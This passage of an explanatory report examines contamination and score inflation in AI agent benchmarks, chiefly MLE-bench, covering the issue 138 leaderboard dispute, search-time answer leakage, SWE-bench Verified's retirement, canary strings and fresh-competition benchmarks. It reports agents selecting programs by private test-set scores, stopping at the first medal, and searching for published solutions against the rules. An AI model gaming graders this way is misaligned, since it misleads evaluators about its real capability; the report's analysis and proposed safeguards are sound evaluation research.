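| PiEvolve with 12 hours and with 24 | Time | 52.0% → 61.3% |

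None of these comparisons isolates the effect of exposure. A newer model usually has newer training data, so a gain from changing the model may come partly from material about MLE-bench in that data. A new version of an agent may include stored advice about the competitions as well as a better search method. Entries also ran on different hardware, ranging from a single V100 (a graphics processor from 2017) to two much faster H100s.

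Tuning can raise a score even if nobody reads the public solutions. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of an agent, and chance moves each version's medal rate by a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above its true medal rate, on average. The team may also keep design choices that happen to suit these 75 competitions, which is the kind of inflation that ConStat can detect.

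An evaluator could estimate the effect of second-order material by adding a control group of old Kaggle competitions that no benchmark uses. These have winners' write-ups but no published agent solutions. The evaluator would run the same scaffold with an old model, trained before October 2024, and a new one. If $B$ is the medal rate on MLE-bench and $C$ the rate on the control competitions, the estimate is

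$$(B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}) - (C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}})$$

In a hypothetical example, if the rate rose from 17% to 60% on MLE-bench and from 17% to 52% on the controls, second-order exposure would account for about 8 points. General improvement and better recall of ordinary write-ups should affect both groups and cancel out. The scaffold must also predate the benchmark or come from people who never tuned it on these tasks, because tuning would favour MLE-bench too. If each group had 75 competitions and the changes had a standard deviation of 40 points across competitions, the standard error would be 6.5 points, so an 8-point effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

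### The dispute over issue 138

In March 2026, a user called timeleft-- opened issue 138 in MLE-bench's GitHub repository. The maintainers had moved two agents, Disarray and LoongFlow, to a separate table for using feedback from the test set. The user had read the published code and reports for the other entries, and complained that the maintainers were applying the rule inconsistently.

Part of the complaint concerned outside knowledge. According to the user, MLE-STAR, KAPSO and MARS+ searched the web during their runs for current models and winning solutions. MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0 came with stored knowledge that included benchmark-specific model recommendations. The leaderboard didn't require teams to disclose any of this, even though MLE-bench's original rules forbid agents from viewing other people's solutions online.

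Jin and colleagues share the concern but note that the papers on MLE-STAR and MARS don't report limiting searches to other competitions, which leaves open whether an agent ever opened a winning solution to the task it was attempting. They also report that ML-Master 2.0 excluded the benchmark's competitions from its sources by name. This removes the most direct leak but could still let in a later edition of the same contest. Neither they nor the user measured how many more medals agents won because of outside knowledge.

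The more serious allegation was that agents still on the main table had used their test scores. Famou-Agent, which held first place there with 64.4%, improves programs by a kind of artificial evolution, in which the fittest candidates become the starting point for new ones. The user found that the evaluator in its public repository computed fitness as

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} + b$$

where $s$ is the score on the private test set, with its sign reversed if lower scores are better. The bonus $b$ is 0 without a medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term always lies between 0 and 1, so any program that earned a medal would outrank every program that didn't.

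Famou-Agent's developers had said that they used feedback "solely from an independently partitioned validation set". The user replied that the repository contained no code for this, and that the team had emptied it on 15 March, after others raised concerns. The code is a strong reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the team used this evaluator for its leaderboard runs. KAPSO is a clearer case because its own paper discloses that a run stops as soon as the official grader awards a medal.

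The user also pointed out that teams had an incentive to disclose less, because a team that admitted using test feedback could lose its place on the main table, while one that revealed nothing counted as compliant. Of the table's 28 entries, 15 had published a complete implementation, eight had published part of their material, and five had published neither code nor a technical report.

The maintainers have since paused new submissions, and Jin and colleagues say that fairness concerns were one of the reasons. At least some submissions had meanwhile begun to include disclosures. warlockee's *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (2026), which proposed a new entry in May, begins with a declaration that the agent received no signals from the held-out test set during its runs. The declaration doesn't cover web searches or stored solutions.

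### Why test-score feedback is a different fault

An agent can exploit test scores without prior knowledge of the competition. Filtering the training data or disabling the internet would not prevent this, because the agent gets the information from the grader during the attempt.

To see how much this can matter, suppose an agent writes 20 programs and each has an independent 10% chance of a medal. If the agent can't tell which are good and picks one at random, it wins a medal 10% of the time. If the run stops at the first medal, the rate is

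$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

The difference would be smaller with real programs, because those from one run resemble each other and an agent can usually identify some of the better ones with its own validation data. But it can still be large: o1-preview's medal rate doubled when Chan and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts instead of a single one. An agent that sees its medal status gets the same benefit while appearing to make only one attempt.

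Prior knowledge may help an agent on a new problem, but the agent can't get test feedback there because nobody has the labels yet. Kaggle's human entrants saw scores as they worked, but not the private scores that decided the result. A benchmark could reproduce this by splitting its test set in two, with one part for feedback and the other for the final score. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a score after each of 100 attempts at an MLE-bench competition and reports the best score of the run. Such a design fairly tests learning from feedback, but the final result is inflated if it comes from the same data as the feedback.

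Test feedback can also lead to second-order contamination. When a team selects a program by its test score, the program contains settings chosen to fit that test set. If the team publishes the program, a later model can learn those settings without access to the grader.

### Finding answers through web search

A published solution can also reach an agent during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with medical questions and agents that search the web in several steps before answering. They distinguish three kinds of exposure:

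- In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include addresses associated with the benchmark, such as a page on a site that hosts datasets. The agent may not have opened any of them.
- In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question or distinctive text around it, but not the answer.
- In explicit answer leakage, it retrieves both the question and the correct answer.

The researchers detected metadata leakage by checking web addresses against a list of patterns. For question-context leakage, they found the longest passage shared by the question and the retrieved text, and divided its length by the question's. A language model judged whether the text also gave the answer. On one hand-checked benchmark, this judge found 83.3% of the answer leaks and produced no false positives.

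The main experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose searches and reasoning are open to inspection. The table shows its accuracy with and without web search, and how often it retrieved an explicit answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
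| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Once the agent retrieved an answer, it usually gave that answer. On MedMCQA, its accuracy was about 95% on the questions whose answers had leaked and 85% on the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, dropping the leaked questions lowers the overall score by two or three points.

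Wang and colleagues report that scores were inflated by up to 4%, with the largest inflation on Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the gap between the full score of 24.8% and the score of 20.8% on questions whose search results contained no suspicious web addresses. But the agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, and dropping those would lower the score by 1.5 points. The questions with suspicious search results may have been easier. On MedXpertQA, search raised accuracy by 12 points although the agent retrieved answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, so most of that gain probably came from finding useful medical information.

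Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, is an even clearer example of how exposure can differ from effect. It visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can have had little effect on the score. The model could already answer nearly all the questions, possibly because it had memorized the answers in training. This is severe contamination under the overlap definition but only slight under the effect definition.

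Limiting the search to reputable sources doesn't always prevent leakage. Another commercial agent, Valyu, retrieved no answers to the MedQA questions, perhaps because it relies on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from those papers. An agent that could search only Kaggle while attempting MLE-bench would have the same problem.

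These percentages don't transfer to machine-learning tasks, because the answer to a medical question may be a single letter, while an agent that finds a competition-winning program still has to make it run on the available hardware. The categories still apply, so finding MLE-bench's repository is metadata leakage, finding a competition's forum but no solution is question-context leakage, and finding the winner's code or another agent's program comes closest to answer leakage.

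### SWE-bench Verified

Software engineering has a precedent for handling an overexposed benchmark. SWE-bench dates from 2023 and takes its problems from 12 public Python repositories. As OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. Its solution must pass tests that the faulty code failed and tests that check that everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these problems.

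OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026, after finding that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

Overly narrow tests and public solutions make each other worse. If a test accepts only the details of the original repair, a model that has memorized that repair passes where a good engineer with a different solution fails. As scores approach the maximum, success on the remaining problems depends increasingly on memorization.

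This is only partly a case of second-order contamination, since the original repairs were public before SWE-bench existed. OpenAI's decision shows that a benchmark can become a poor measure of progress while its scores are still rising, though it doesn't establish how much later solutions and discussions contributed to the contamination.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. But *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Replacing a benchmark removes past exposure, but the new one still needs the checks that revealed the old one's faults.

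### Disclosure and marker strings

Issue 138 proposed a single leaderboard with extra columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test feedback, so that readers could compare agents that worked under similar conditions. This would help with knowledge that developers add to a scaffold, because they know what they put there. It would help much less with a model's training data, which teams building agents on other companies' models can't inspect.

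The columns also depend on teams being honest. A version of the leaderboard whose latest entry dates from 14 February 2026 already had a column for known leakage, but the maintainers marked it only when a team reported its own leak. An "unverified" label for entries without published code would reduce the advantage of saying nothing. Disclosure isn't enough for test feedback, because a score chosen with the test labels doesn't belong in the same ranking as scores chosen without them.

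A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's creator puts in every file, with a request that developers exclude any document containing it from training. Developers can find these documents with a simple text search. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on a marked file or a copy.

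Marker strings work best for files that the benchmark's authors control, such as graders and run records. People who copy a solution into a blog post or paste a table of results into a paper usually leave the string out, and Kaggle's older write-ups never had one. Excluding only marked files would therefore miss much of the same information elsewhere. Exact matching had a similar limitation in the deletion experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, where it left many passages recoverable.

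### New competitions and retirement

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) avoids old solutions by using four recent Kaggle competitions with tabular data, the earliest from late October 2025. Pinchuk tested ten models whose stated training cutoffs were all earlier, and disabled internet access during the runs. Each model had 4, 10 or 20 minutes per attempt, and the results are medians of five successful runs. A grader outside the agent's workspace held the test labels. MiniMax-M2.1-TEE, a model with downloadable weights, had the best aggregate score on all four tasks.

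The complete suite cost about $10 to run, so small research groups could afford to do this regularly. But four tasks are too few to represent machine-learning engineering. The scores also run from 0 for the worst of the ten models to 1 for the best, so they don't measure how the agents compare with people. In one competition, the leading models' errors differed by only a few ten-thousandths.

The tasks are also partly familiar. Two come from Kaggle's Playground Series of practice contests, and MLE-bench includes two contests from its tabular predecessor. Experience with such contests is legitimate preparation for new ones, but models that score well on them may not do as well on less standardized work. Five of the ten models came out in December 2025, after the earliest competition began, so their developers could have added material from after the stated cutoffs.

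New competitions also stay new only briefly. Pinchuk published the run logs and code so that others could check the results, and these files are now available as training data for the next generation of models. An evaluator can delay the problem by keeping some tasks private, but outsiders then have less chance to find faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set of tasks when its replacement is ready. Researchers could still use the retired set to debug agents or compare scaffolds running on the same model, but not to claim that a new model will do equally well on new problems.

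Rather than wait for a scandal, evaluators could run each leading agent on a few new competitions and retire the old set when scores on the two sets differ by more than a fixed margin. A benchmark can also become useless without contamination if most agents win nearly every medal.

### When a lesson from the benchmark becomes know-how

Some of what researchers learn from a benchmark is useful outside it. Jin and colleagues give an example from a competition to forecast the electricity that Estonian customers with solar panels produce and consume. The competition supplies the latest customer data and results only after a two-day delay. One agent, given no advice, trained on data that it wouldn't have when making its forecasts. Its average error was 29 on its own validation data but 234 on the real test. Another agent, given advice from earlier competitions, accounted for the delay, and its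 average error was 32 on validation data and 57 on the real test.

The advice came from contests about COVID-19 cases, retail sales and small businesses. Its main lesson, to match every input to the date when it would become available, is useful in almost any forecasting job. A note that a particular network won a particular contest would have been much less useful here. When Jin and colleagues wrote advice for a whole subject area, they kept a recommendation only if several competitions or a general type of task supported it, and they stated the conditions under which it applied.

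Lessons from MLE-bench can meet the same standard. For example, continuing to improve a solution while time remains, as AIDE does, is good engineering in any competition. But a list of the models that earned medals on each of the 75 tasks is a set of stored answers, and a reminder to look for labels left in the test folder mostly helps an agent exploit the benchmark's faults.

A general lesson can still inflate scores on the benchmark it came from. Suppose researchers compare 20 training routines on MLE-bench and publish the winner. The routine may be good practice, but they chose it partly because it happened to suit these tasks. An agent that uses the routine on a new competition is applying know-how, but on MLE-bench, part of its advantage comes from the earlier test results.

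Jin and colleagues' advice excluded any competition that the target could have influenced. By the same rule, lessons from agents' MLE-bench results are acceptable preparation for a new contest but not for another run on the same 75 tasks.

The rule also matters for agents that write notes to themselves. An agent that keeps its notes from one competition to the next is learning as an engineer would, but if it attempts a newer competition before an older one, its notes can carry later knowledge into the older one. Tam and colleagues avoid this by starting each task with an empty library of lessons. This cleanly measures learning within a task but leaves out learning across tasks, which would be valuable in a real job.

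Applying the rule strictly to language models would be impractical, because widely repeated lessons soon lose their visible connection with the benchmark. An evaluator can instead test a lesson on competitions that weren't used to discover it. If it helps there about as much as on MLE-bench, it is know-how, though old MLE-bench scores may still need a correction for tuning. If a lesson is already standard, the evaluator can tell it to every agent. Pinchuk did something like this by giving all ten models instructions focused on XGBoost for the 20-minute runs, so no model gained an advantage by being the only one to think of XGBoost.
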